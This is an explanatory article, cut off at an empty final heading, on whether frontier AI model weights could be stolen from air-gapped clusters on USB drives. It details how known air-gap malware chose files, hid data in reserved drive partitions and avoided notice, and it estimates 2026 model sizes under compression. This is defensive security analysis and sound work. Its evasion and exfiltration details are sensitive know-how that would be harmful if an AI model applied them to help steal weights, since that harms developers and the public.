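# Can a frontier AI model be carried out on a USB drive? Air-gap malware, the size of model weights, and the limits of removable media

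## The size argument and the terms it uses

An air-gapped network is a computer network with no connection to any other network. Its owners put up with a good deal of inconvenience so that nobody can reach it from the internet. Spies have still stolen data from such networks, usually by getting malicious software onto the USB drives that staff carry in and out. AI developers have reason to study that history because the trained core of an AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and keeping those files on an isolated network is among the strongest protections available.

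One reassuring argument is that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) looks too big to steal by USB drive. The spy software took office documents, while a whole frontier model fills about a terabyte or more. Testing this argument requires defining some terms and units and specifying which kind of theft is meant.

### Air gaps and the drives that cross them

Air gaps typically protect voting systems and industrial control systems, such as those that run pipelines, power grids and nuclear centrifuges, according to the security company ESET (2021). Its researchers surveyed all 17 publicly known families of malware built to attack isolated networks.

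People use the term "air gap" loosely. One definition from internet standards documents, which members of an industry mailing list debated in 2022, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them only manually, under human control. In that thread, Josefowitz (2022) expected that if something was described as air-gapped, nobody could overcome the separation without physical manipulation. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* excludes wireless links as well as cables. None of these definitions excludes a person with a drive, so a network whose staff carry data in and out every day is still air-gapped.

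People carry drives to and from isolated machines because the machines need files from outside, and people outside need files from them. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two examples from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment: staff bring in firmware updates, and they take out log data so that specialists elsewhere can diagnose faults. USB flash drives are the common choice, and NIST also lists external hard drives, CDs and DVDs. These are all removable media, meaning storage that a person can remove and carry, as are memory cards and tapes. Engineers jokingly call moving data this way "sneakernet", after the shoes of the person carrying it. An isolated AI cluster would presumably have a sneakernet too, with software patches going in and logs or results coming out.

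Air-gap malware uses this traffic to move code and files across the gap. In the usual case, as ESET describes it, the attackers first infect an internet-connected computer, for instance through a malicious email attachment. Their software watches for newly inserted USB drives and places malicious code on them. An employee then carries a drive to an isolated computer, where the code runs either by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or when someone opens what looks like a normal document. The malware collects files from the isolated computer and stores them on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the software there sends the files to the attackers. USB drives carried the data in every case ESET surveyed. Academic researchers have shown other ways across an air gap, such as sound or stray radio emissions, but ESET found no publicly disclosed attack that used one.

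### What a thief gets from model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, also called parameters, that training adjusts until the model performs well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. RAND names only two other things the thief would need. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The second is the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

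Money is not the only concern. A developer that offers its model over the internet can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what goes in and out, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Someone running a private copy faces no screening and has no account to lose, and can use the model, in Anthropic's phrase, "without deployment protections". Nor can the developer call a copy back. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly in at least one case and arguably two; its references are to press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. (All this concerns models whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer publishes them, guarding any particular copy has no point.)

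The security term for such a theft is exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), quoting a NIST standard, defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". The definition does not specify a route, so it covers data taken out over a cable, on a drive or in somebody's head.

Any protection that size gives applies only to a model's weights, and much of what else an AI developer wants to keep secret is small. RAND notes that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out from memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak full weights through side channels (signals such as a computer's power use or electromagnetic emissions),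 because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. The same channels could still leak a cryptographic key, which is far smaller and would let a thief who already held an encrypted copy of the weights decrypt it.

### Units

Storage sizes here are in bytes and in powers of ten, as drive makers count them.

| Unit | Bytes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Megabyte (MB) | 1 million | About a minute of music as an MP3 file |
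| Gigabyte (GB) | 1 billion | About an hour of standard-definition video |
| Terabyte (TB) | 1 trillion | About 250,000 phone photographs of 4 MB each |

Some software, including Windows, counts in powers of two instead, so it shows a 1 TB drive as roughly 931 GB even though no capacity is missing.

A byte is eight bits. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which causes confusion. A home connection sold as "one gigabit" moves at most 125 MB per second, so a terabyte takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours, to transfer.

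Bits also describe how finely a model's weights are stored. The size of the weights in bytes is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

so a model with one trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The number of parameters is the same each time, and storing them more coarsely can cost some quality. For a thief the figure of interest is therefore the effective size: the smallest number of bytes from which one could recover a model worth having.

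### Three kinds of theft

Discussions of weight theft often run together three crimes that have little in common where volume is concerned.

In the first, malware copies the weights onto a drive and an unwitting carrier takes it out. The carrier is an employee who moves the drive for some ordinary purpose and does not know what else is on it. The attackers cannot choose the drive, its free space, how long it stays plugged in or when it next returns to a connected computer, and they need the carrier not to notice anything odd.

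An insider, by contrast, has authorised access and takes data deliberately. They can buy a drive for the purpose, choose a quiet hour and come back the next day for more. They may still be deceived about who benefits, since RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and invent a cause to suit the employee's convictions. But unlike an unwitting carrier, they know that data are leaving. Experts whom RAND interviewed generally agreed that people inside the organisation are a significant source of risk.

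In a minority of the cases in ESET's survey, the malware never touched an internet-connected computer, and everything indicated that an operator or collaborator on site prepared the drive and later extracted the stolen files from it. The malware collected the files, but in terms of how much data could be carried out, these cases are closer to insider theft, because the accomplice could have picked a larger drive.

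Theft over a network needs no carrier. It is limited by the speed of the connection and the time before somebody notices, and the defender owns the line and can meter it. Developers already use the size of weights as a defence against this kind of theft. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" controls on the rate at which data may leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before detection. Those controls govern outbound network traffic, so they do not apply to weights carried out on a drive.

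An air gap should rule out theft over a network, but in practice isolation can fail. One expert told RAND that on classified networks that test for leaks, unintended communication events happened about 300 times a year. RAND also warns that staff rushing to fix a critical fault may connect outside equipment to a system meant to stay isolated. In RAND's view, investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, so even a sound argument about malware on USB drives would not rule out theft by insiders or over networks.

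### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the size argument about malware and removable media runs as follows.

1. Known air-gap malware moved small volumes of data.
2. The weights of a frontier model are thousands of times larger.
3. The most that can leave on removable media is something close to those past volumes.
4. Therefore nobody can take a whole model out of an isolated cluster this way.

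RAND makes a weaker claim. It lists as a working assumption that frontier models are terabytes in size and will keep growing, which makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". A reader can accept this and still reject step 4, because a theft that is easier to prevent may still succeed where nobody is monitoring for it.

The evidence for step 1 comes from analysts who took captured malware apart. They can report which file types it collected, whether it skipped files above a certain size and where on the drive it hid the results. This evidence is concrete, but it covers only malware that somebody found, which is why step 1 is limited to known malware. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back from customers' machines, and, as ESET acknowledges, air-gapped machines send none. Several of the families ESET studied were active for years before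 anyone exposed them. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

Step 2 is mostly arithmetic. Anyone can look up the file sizes of models with published weights, but outsiders have to estimate the size of closed models, sometimes on weak evidence. RAND, for example, cites a 2023 podcast interview for its figure of terabytes for GPT-4. The ratio between the size of a model and the size of a typical theft also depends on the theft chosen for comparison. A 1 TB model is 10,000 times the size of 100 MB of stolen data but only 1,000 times the size of 1 GB, and compressing the model reduces either ratio.

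Step 3 differs from the other steps because it infers a limit on what attackers could take from a record of what they did take, and most disagreement about the argument should be about this inference. Past volumes might have been small because the drives were small, because copying more would have exposed the malware, or because the documents the spies wanted were small. Only the first two explanations would support a limit of some sort. Choosing between the three requires data on drive capacities and write speeds, both now and at the time of the attacks, evidence from the malware's design about why it copied so little, and the record of what people have deliberately carried out of secure places.

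Step 4 follows only with further assumptions that the short version omits. One is that the theft has to happen in a single trip. Another is that the thief needs every weight. RAND treats it as an open question whether a portion of the weights would be useful, though in discussing a different attack, in which someone reconstructs weights from a model's answers. The evidence for this step is a calculation of how many trips, drives and weeks the theft would take, set against the chance that somebody notices.

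Even if the conclusion is correct, it applies only to copies behind an air gap. Customers reach commercial models over the internet, so RAND's strictest security level exempts weights in production use from complete isolation. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet meet that level.

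## How much data air-gap malware was built to carry

The size argument starts from the claim that known air-gap malware moved small volumes of data. "Volume" can mean several things here, and published analyses cover some of them much better than others. It can mean a cap written into the malware, such as an instruction to skip any file above a given size, or the reserved space that the malware sets aside for itself on a USB drive. It can also mean the total stolen, which is the number of bytes that reached the attackers over the whole operation.

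Analysts can find the malware's file-size cap in captured code and measure the space it reserves on an infected drive. The total amount of data taken would usually have to come from the attackers' own servers, and investigators seldom publish it. It can't be calculated from the other two figures, because a cap of 20 MB per file doesn't show how many files were taken, and the attackers can fill and empty 500 MB of reserved space on every trip the drive makes.

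### What the 17 frameworks had in common

ESET calls each of the 17 families in its 2021 survey a "framework" because most of them consist of several programs that work together on the two sides of an air gap. All 17 relied on USB drives, ran on Windows and spied. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* notes that even Stuxnet, the worm best known for sabotage, collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the computers it infected. Three of the 17 (Brutal Kangaroo, Emotional Simian and EZCheese) are known only from the intelligence documents in the Vault 7 leaks, and ESET never found a working copy of them to examine.

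About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Their operators could not change the malware's instructions once it was on the isolated network, so they had to decide beforehand what it should take. The filter in the code of these tools is therefore a nearly complete record of what the attackers wanted. The other half could also receive commands, though most accepted only a few, such as to steal files whose names matched a pattern or to run a program from the drive.

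ESET also found that some frameworks ran once, stole what they were instructed to steal and left nothing behind on the computer, while others installed themselves permanently and spread through the isolated network. A tool that stays for years can take more data than one that runs for a few minutes, whatever its caps.

### GoldenJackal's filters

The most detailed public account of such filters concerns GoldenJackal, an espionage group that has attacked governments and diplomats since at least 2019. In October 2024 ESET described two toolsets that the group had used against isolated systems, one at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and the other at a national government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

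The 2019 set included a file collector that ESET named GoldenRobo. It tried every drive letter from A to Z and used Robocopy, a copying utility that comes with Windows, to gather 17 types of file: Office documents, PDFs and rich text, TIFF and JPEG images, ZIP and RAR archives, and files that hold certificates, encryption keys or settings for private network connections. It ignored anything older than seven days. The command set no limit on file size, although Robocopy has an option for one. GoldenRobo then packed the files into a single ZIP archive and sent it to the attackers' server.

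ESET saw GoldenRobo running on the internet-connected computer, where it took files off the USB drive and sent them on. Another program must have copied those files from the isolated computer to the drive, but ESET has not observed it. Nobody outside the group can say how much data that program could copy.

The later toolset had two collectors, which ESET named GoldenUsbCopy and GoldenUsbGo. Both waited for someone to insert a USB drive into an infected computer, then copied selected files from the drive into an encrypted container on the computer's disk for other tools to send out. Their limits therefore restricted how much the attackers collected from a drive, not how much a drive could carry.

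GoldenUsbCopy read its limits from a configuration file, so its operators could change them without rewriting the program. The settings covered the maximum file size, container size and file age, as well as the permitted file types, which in the case ESET saw were Word, PDF and OpenDocument text files. ESET does not give the values of the size settings. If adding more files would have pushed the container over its limit, the program left them out and recorded their locations. It also kept fingerprints of the files it had already handled to avoid taking the same one twice.

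GoldenUsbGo seems to be the later version, and it is simpler. Its limits were fixed in the code:

- a file could be no larger than 20 MB;
- somebody had to have changed it within the past 14 days;
- it had to be a PDF, a Word document or one of two kinds of script.

The program exempted any file whose name contained a word such as "pass", "login" or "key" from all of these tests, including the size limit. The 20 MB cap is the most precise in this literature, but it applied to each file separately. The container had no limit, and the program would keep adding files to it for as long as it found new ones, so the cap can't be compared directly with a terabyte of weights.

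Another tool in the 2022 set, GoldenAce, spread other programs by USB drive and retrieved files from a hidden folder on the drive. ESET thinks a companion program probably filled that folder with stolen files, but did not see that program's contents. GoldenAce could be used against isolated systems, though it was not built specifically for them. The collection rules for both GoldenJackal campaigns are public, but the step that put files onto the drive is still largely inferred.

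### Space reserved on the drive

For ProjectSauron, by contrast, the known figure is the amount of space reserved on the USB drive. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered this espionage platform in September 2015 and found it in more than 30 organisations. According to Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron*, one of the platform's modules reformatted USB drives to make the ordinary partition, the part Windows displays, slightly smaller. The module used the several hundred megabytes this freed at the end of the drive for an encrypted partition that Windows does not recognise. That partition held one directory for incoming data and another for outgoing data.

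One drive could carry at most several hundred megabytes in that hidden area per trip, though no theft of that size is known. Kaspersky dates the platform's activity from June 2011 to April 2016. A drive that left with 500 MB every week for that whole period would have moved about 125 GB, while one that made only two such trips would have moved 1 GB. Kaspersky says only that it registered "a few cases" in which the platform got into isolated networks, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the actual total.

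Kaspersky does not explain why the attackers took so little of the drive. One plausible reason is that the owner could notice the missing space. Windows already shows a drive as smaller than its label, so an owner used to that may overlook another few hundred megabytes, but would be much more likely to notice if half the drive were missing.

Fanny, a worm from 2008, reserved far less. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* puts its hidden storage at approximately 1 MB. This space was mainly for messages. Fanny stored facts about the isolated computer there (the Windows version, the names of the machine, its user and the company, and the list of running programs), and operators used it to send commands back. One command copied a chosen file from the computer to the USB drive as a hidden file, which did not have to fit into the 1 MB.

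Flame, which security companies exposed in 2012, kept stolen files in a hidden database on the memory stick. *FLAME* (Botezatu, 2012), an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, reports that the malware graded each file, with Word, PowerPoint and Excel files highest, engineering drawings in the middle and JPEG pictures lowest. If the database was full, Flame deleted lower-grade files to make room for a higher-grade one. When the stick returned to a connected computer, Flame collected the documents there and then deleted them from the stick, which freed space for more.

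Botezatu doesn't give the database's size, but his account is the best evidence that space was a constraint, since Flame's developers probably wouldn't have written rules for a full database unless they expected it to fill. They dealt with the shortage by ranking files by their value to a spy and reusing the same space on the next trip.

### Other tools, and the documented limits side by side

USBStealer is the oldest of the 17 frameworks, with a version that appears to date from May 2005. ESET's *Sednit espionage group attacking air-gapped networks* (2014) attributes it to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear. Its automatic routine took only files with any of three extensions that encryption programs use for storing keys, plus a handful of files with particular names. ESET found hardly any trace of most of those names on the internet and concluded that they probably belonged to private software,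 which means the attackers knew their targets in detail before they wrote the list.

USBStealer's operators could then request more files. They could have the malware write a list of file names to the drive, choose from the list, and send back a command to copy files by location and by how recently they had been modified. They could also leave a command that the malware ran each time the computer started. If a copy to the drive failed, the malware kept the files in a folder on the isolated computer and tried again with the next suitable drive. ESET describes no size limit at any step.

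ESET (2020) described Ramsay as a framework for collecting sensitive documents, apparently still in development, with few known victims. It attached the stolen data to ordinary Word files, which still opened normally, according to SC Media. How the data then left the isolated network is unknown. ESET suspected that a separate program searched for the altered files, but had not identified it.

USBCulprit, which had been active since 2014, also targeted documents. Kaspersky's *Sophisticated APT group targeting high-profile entities in Southeast Asia sharpens its toolkit* describes it as scanning various locations on a computer for documents with certain extensions and transferring them to connected USB drives. In Dark Reading's *Kaspersky IDs Sophisticated New Malware Targeted at Air-Gapped Systems*, Kaspersky's Mark Lechtik explained that it had no means of communicating over a network, so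 it could get data out only on physical media.

In spring 2022, Kaspersky's industrial security team found another set of tools in a campaign against industrial organisations. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Common TTPs of attacks against industrial organizations. Implants for gathering data* (2023) reports that the tools collected Office documents and images and took screenshots. Before infecting a drive, the attackers had the malware copy the drive's folder structure without the files' contents, and they evidently studied that structure for some time.

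The TetrisPhantom campaign spied on Asia-Pacific governments through secure USB drives, which encrypt their contents. Additional modules stole files, according to TechRadar's *Dangerous new malware can crack encrypted USB drives*. CybersecAsia's *TetrisPhantom campaign exploits secure USB drives to spy on APAC governments* reports that the same or different secure drives could then carry the stolen information to other machines.

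The table gathers what these accounts document. A dash does not mean that the malware had no limit.

| Malware | What it collected | Cap or reserved space | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| USBStealer | Encryption keys and a few named files; others on request | Optional limit on the age of requested files; no size cap described | ESET |
| Fanny | System information; chosen files on command | About 1 MB hidden area for information and commands | Kaspersky |
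| Flame | Office documents first, pictures last | Hidden database of unstated size; better files displace worse ones | Botezatu |
| ProjectSauron | Documents, encryption keys, configuration files | Several hundred MB in a hidden partition | Kaspersky |
| USBCulprit | Documents with certain extensions | – | Kaspersky |
| Brutal Kangaroo | – | – (known only from leaked documents) | SecurityWeek |
| GoldenRobo | 17 file types, changed within 7 days | No size cap in its copying command | ESET |
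| Ramsay | Sensitive documents | – (attached stolen data to Word files) | SC Media |
| Industrial campaign, 2022 | Office documents, images, screenshots | No size cap described | Kaspersky ICS CERT |
| GoldenUsbCopy | Word, PDF and OpenDocument text files | Adjustable caps on file and container; values unpublished | ESET |
| GoldenUsbGo | PDF and Word files and scripts, changed within 14 days; any file with a telling name | 20 MB per file, with exemptions; no cap on container | ESET |
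| TetrisPhantom | Files from government computers | – | TechRadar |

Some tools were less selective. Trend Micro's *USB Thief Malware Targets Air-gapped Systems* says that USB Thief, another of the 17 frameworks, could steal "huge volumes of data" once it had access to a machine. The phrase has no figure attached, and what seemed huge to a security company may be small compared with a frontier model. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists a tool called Machete that could copy files from every drive into a hidden folder on a removable one. Machete is not among ESET's 17, so it is weaker evidence about isolated networks, but it does show that a spy tool can copy files to removable media without selecting only recent documents.

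### The missing totals

ESET, Kaspersky and Bitdefender do not report how much data USBStealer, Fanny, Flame, ProjectSauron or the GoldenJackal tools carried out of isolated networks. The amounts could range from a few kilobytes of encryption keys to many gigabytes of documents.

Analysts lack figures for how much data air-gap malware has stolen mainly because of the evidence they have, rather than because of reticence. They usually start from a captured program, which contains its instructions but no record of how much it has sent. Security companies also don't see the files leave an isolated machine. Even control of the attackers' infrastructure may not reveal the amount stolen. Kaspersky took over the address of Fanny's command server and counted more than 11,200 distinct internet addresses contacting it over five months. That count gives an idea of how many computers were still infected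 years after the worm's release, but not of how much data it had stolen.

The missing totals matter more the longer an operation runs, because even a few megabytes per trip can add up to a large collection. ESET believes that Sednit used USBStealer for almost ten years, and the malware's standing orders suggest that its operators planned to collect data gradually.

The first step of the size argument, that known air-gap malware moved small volumes of data, claims slightly more than the evidence supports, because the total volumes are unknown. The analyses do indicate that most of the well-documented tools looked for small files and, where the container size is public, carried them in containers of modest size.

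### Why the loads were small

The simplest reason is that spies mostly want documents, which are small. Suppose a diplomat's drive holds 200 files that changed in the past fortnight, averaging 1 MB each. Together they take up 200 MB. Even if every file were 20 MB, the largest size GoldenUsbGo permitted, the total would be 4 GB, so GoldenJackal had no need to design for more.

Some of the most valuable files are smaller still. ProjectSauron searched for the keys, configuration files and server addresses of an encryption program that many of its target organisations used for voice, email and documents. USBStealer's automatic routine also gave priority to keys. An encryption key is very small, but the right one may let an eavesdropper read a great deal of traffic collected elsewhere.

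Selection also leaves the attackers less to search through after the theft. One GoldenJackal tool, GoldenBlacklist, went through stolen email and kept only messages with attachments, discarding any that involved addresses on a list of unwanted senders and recipients. Many of those addresses belonged to newsletters and press offices. ESET remarks that the group must have been operating for some time to build such a list.

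Large transfers also attract attention. Kaspersky lists large volumes of exfiltrated data among the features that made earlier espionage groups vulnerable to exposure, and it says that ProjectSauron's developers tried hard to avoid those mistakes. To keep traffic low, ProjectSauron used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to send out only basic facts about the infected computer. Botezatu similarly describes Flame as slow and full of delays, which made it hard to notice. Most of this evidence concerns networks, however, where a defender can watch the traffic. On a USB drive, the owner might instead notice a full disk, missing capacity or a light that keeps blinking after they have finished copying. None of the analyses measures how much malware could copy before an ordinary employee noticed.

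Unless the attackers have someone on site, data carried across the gap on a drive still has to reach them over the internet from an ordinary office computer. GoldenRobo encoded its archive as plain text before sending it, a common method that makes data about a third larger. GoldenMailer, from the later toolset, emailed stolen archives as attachments, one per message, under the subject line "Press realese" [sic]. It numbered the archives with three digits. If each archive were 20 MB, a full run of 1,000 would come to 20 GB and require 1,000 emails.

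This last constraint is less rigid than it appears from GoldenMailer. The same group also had GoldenDrive, a tool that uploaded files to Google Drive. It handled one file at a time, which limited the number of files but not their size. The attackers in the 2022 industrial campaign used Dropbox. In the minority of ESET's cases where an accomplice on site appears to have collected the drive, nobody needed to send anything from the victim's connected network.

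### A technical ceiling or a choice of target

On this evidence, the malware carried little data mainly because the attackers wanted only certain files. The filters sort files by type, age, name and value, and a program that was only short of space would not need most of those criteria. Where size limits do appear, the attackers chose them. GoldenUsbCopy's operators could change its limit in a settings file, and its apparent successor had no limit on the size of the container. GoldenRobo's copying command had no size limit and accepted ZIP and RAR archives, so in principle it could have selected an archive of many gigabytes if someone had changed it that week. It is unclear whether the rest of the toolset could have handled such a file, and no public case shows air-gap malware carrying one.

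Flame and ProjectSauron are the best evidence that a thief who depends on an unwitting carrier faces real limits on how much data he can take. Flame's database could run out of room, and ProjectSauron's hidden partition had a fixed size, which its developers probably kept small to avoid discovery. But these limits come from the need to stay hidden on somebody else's drive, so they vary with the drive's size and how closely its owner looks at it. ProjectSauron's developers judged several hundred megabytes safe or sufficient on drives in use between 2011 and 2016.

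Most of these tools would not have collected an AI model without changes. Model weights are not Word documents, and the files are usually far larger than 20 MB. The 17 frameworks also ran only on Windows, whereas AI clusters generally run Linux. An attacker would therefore have to build something new, but this should give defenders only modest comfort, because the groups in this record habitually built tools for one victim at a time. GoldenUsbGo had a particular user's name written into it, and USBStealer searched for private software that few people had heard of. A group that wanted model weights would write its filters to find them, and the sizes of the documents that earlier groups stole would not limit it.

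## How large frontier model weights are, as stored and after compression

Frontier weights are thousands of times larger than the loads that air-gap malware carried. Anyone can check this for models with published weights by calculating their size in bytes, which is parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8. The number of bits per parameter can change after training, so correct figures for the same model can differ by a factor of four.

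### Kimi K3 as a worked example

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take

2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 trillion bytes, or 5.6 TB

and at 4 bits each they would take 1.4 TB. The actual download is 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported, so Moonshot published something close to the 4-bit size.

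The extra 160 GB comes at least partly from the format, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives as MXFP4. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so MXFP4 extends their range by grouping weights in blocks of 32 and adding an 8-bit scaling factor to each block. This brings storage to 4.25 bits per weight, at which the whole model would take 1.49 TB. The last 70 GB or so probably comes from parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision. The full download averages about 4.5 bits per parameter.

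The weights are split across many files. One user's copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, has 118 files. Nearly all of its size is in 96 weight files, most of them about 17 GB each. A file that size is about 850 times the 20 MB cap that the spy tool GoldenUsbGo normally applies.

A model's count of "activated" parameters understates how much data a thief would have to copy. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few at a time. Moonshot reports that the model uses 16 of 896 experts for any one token, and activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters would take only 52 GB, but the choice of experts changes from token to token, so a working copy needs all the experts, or at least most of them.

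### Other large open models

The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model*, from August 2026, called Kimi K3 the largest open model ever released. Its successor is no bigger. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Moonshot published that model on Hugging Face in November. The Chinese news site behind IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives it 2.8 trillion parameters again, and puts the files at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Those are the results of the formula, and the real download is probably somewhat larger than 1.4 TB, as it was for Kimi K3. (The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* carries the tag "8-bit precision". This may only mean that the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte.)

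A model's parameter count alone doesn't determine its file size. Alibaba's Qwen team, which released Qwen3.8 in August 2026, lists 2.4 trillion parameters for it, fewer than Kimi K3 has, but the 16-bit version is about three times as large as the Kimi K3 download. vLLM, an open-source project for running large models, gives sizes for several versions in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*. Converted from binary to decimal units, they are 4.89 TB at 16 bits, 2.50 TB at 8 bits, and 1.45 or 1.59 TB at 4 bits, depending on the format. The Hugging Face user dudeman2512 made a separate 8-bit version, which *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8* lists at 2,453 GB, about half the 16-bit size. The formula predicts 2,400 GB at 8 bits.

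DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller. DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for the April version, with 49 billion active for each token. For the August version, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026) lists 1.65 trillion, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, notes that the model's own card lists 1.7 trillion. The difference may come from a component that DeepSeek included in the August files to speed up output.

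Neither DeepSeek's document nor NVIDIA's gives a file size, but the formula gives a range. NVIDIA's software catalogue describes the experts as stored at 4 bits and everything else at 8. The parameters outside the experts are used for every token, so they can't number much more than the 49 billion active parameters. If the 4-bit format has the same overhead as Kimi K3's, the April version is an estimated 850 to 875 GB and the August version an estimated 875 to 900 GB.

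The French company Mistral published a model with 1 trillion parameters in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

| Model | Parameters | Calculated at 16 bits | Calculated at 4 bits | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | – |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 1.2 TB | 4.89 TB at 16 bits; 1.45–1.59 TB at 4 bits |
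| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB | – (estimate: 0.85–0.9 TB) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | – |

"About a terabyte or more" is therefore a fair description of the largest open models of 2026 at 4 bits per weight, but at 16 bits they are closer to several terabytes.

RAND assumed that frontier models would keep growing, and so far open models have. The Next Web, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia is building a model of more than a trillion parameters to follow one of 550 billion. File size need not grow as fast as the number of parameters, though, because a developer that doubles the parameters and halves the bits used to store each one ends up with files of the same size.

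### Why a 4-bit copy often exists already

A thief who wants the 4-bit version may not have to make it, because the operator may already have done so. According to vLLM, running Qwen3.8 at 16 bits takes 24 Nvidia B300 chips, while a 4-bit version fits on eight. An operator with many customers would save a great deal of money by using the smaller version, provided it works about as well.

Moonshot dealt with that condition through quantization-aware training, which applies coarse rounding to the weights during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. Moonshot did this from supervised fine-tuning onward, the stage after the main training in which a model learns from example answers. The quality figures for Kimi K3 therefore already include the effect of 4-bit storage. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot reports 93.5 for Kimi K3, 92.6 for Anthropic's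 Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Moonshot's own comparisons, and Kimi K3 trails on many of the others, but they put a 1.56 TB model close to the best closed models of its time.

Developers can also round a model's weights after training. NVIDIA did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared its 4-bit version with a baseline labelled 8-bit on six tests. The 4-bit version did slightly better on three and slightly worse on three. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, it scored 88.42 against 88.51. NVIDIA ran most of the tests only once, so differences this small mean little. The comparison also probably makes 4-bit rounding look better than it is, because DeepSeek had already stored the experts at 4 bits and NVIDIA converted only the experts.

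Within a data centre, a terabyte can be moved in minutes. vLLM reports loading the 1.45 TB version of Qwen3.8 from shared storage in 306 seconds, or about 4.7 GB per second. An operator's machines read the whole model whenever they start up, so reading all the weights is not in itself a sign of theft.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so every public figure is an estimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) examines how far a thief could shrink a model before sending it out over a network. Its calculations use an order-of-magnitude assumption of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each for a model similar to GPT-4, which comes to 3.6 TB. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model would take 0.9 TB.

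GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of its successors. We can't infer size from test scores either, because better training can make a smaller model match a larger one. The open models achieve near-frontier performance with about 1.5 TB of weights, but a closed model could be much larger. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters would need 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 20 TB at 16.

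### Training checkpoints and fine-tuning add-ons

All these figures are for deployed weights, the files needed to run a finished model. Developers also store checkpoints, snapshots saved during training so that it can resume after a fault. Checkpoints are much larger because they include the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter. A typical checkpoint stores both averages and a copy of the weight at 32 bits each, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 33.6 TB for a model the size of Kimi K3. Developers differ in what they save. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a newer optimiser that keeps only one running average for most parameters. At 8 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of V4 Pro would take up roughly 13 TB.

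A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimiser state. It helps continue the original training run smoothly, but a thief could fine-tune the weights without it. Running or fine-tuning the model therefore requires stealing less data than a full checkpoint contains.

Fine-tuning add-ons are at the other end of the scale. Instead of changing all of a model's weights, a developer can train a small set of extra ones to add to the originals. The usual form is the LoRA adapter, which replaces the change to each large table of weights with the product of two narrow tables. The "rank" is the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, which is the width of Qwen3.8, a rank-32 adapter needs

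32 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 524,288 numbers

where the full table has about 67 million, 128 times as many. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a rank-32 adapter for coding built on a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters. If the same ratio held there, the adapter would have about 210 million parameters and take some 420 MB at 16 bits.

An add-on that small would fit into the several hundred megabytes that ProjectSauron hid on a USB drive. It works only with the model it was made for, so stealing it would not give a thief a closed frontier model. But if an organisation fine-tunes an open model on secret data, the add-on may be the only secret part, since a thief can download the rest.

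### Effective size

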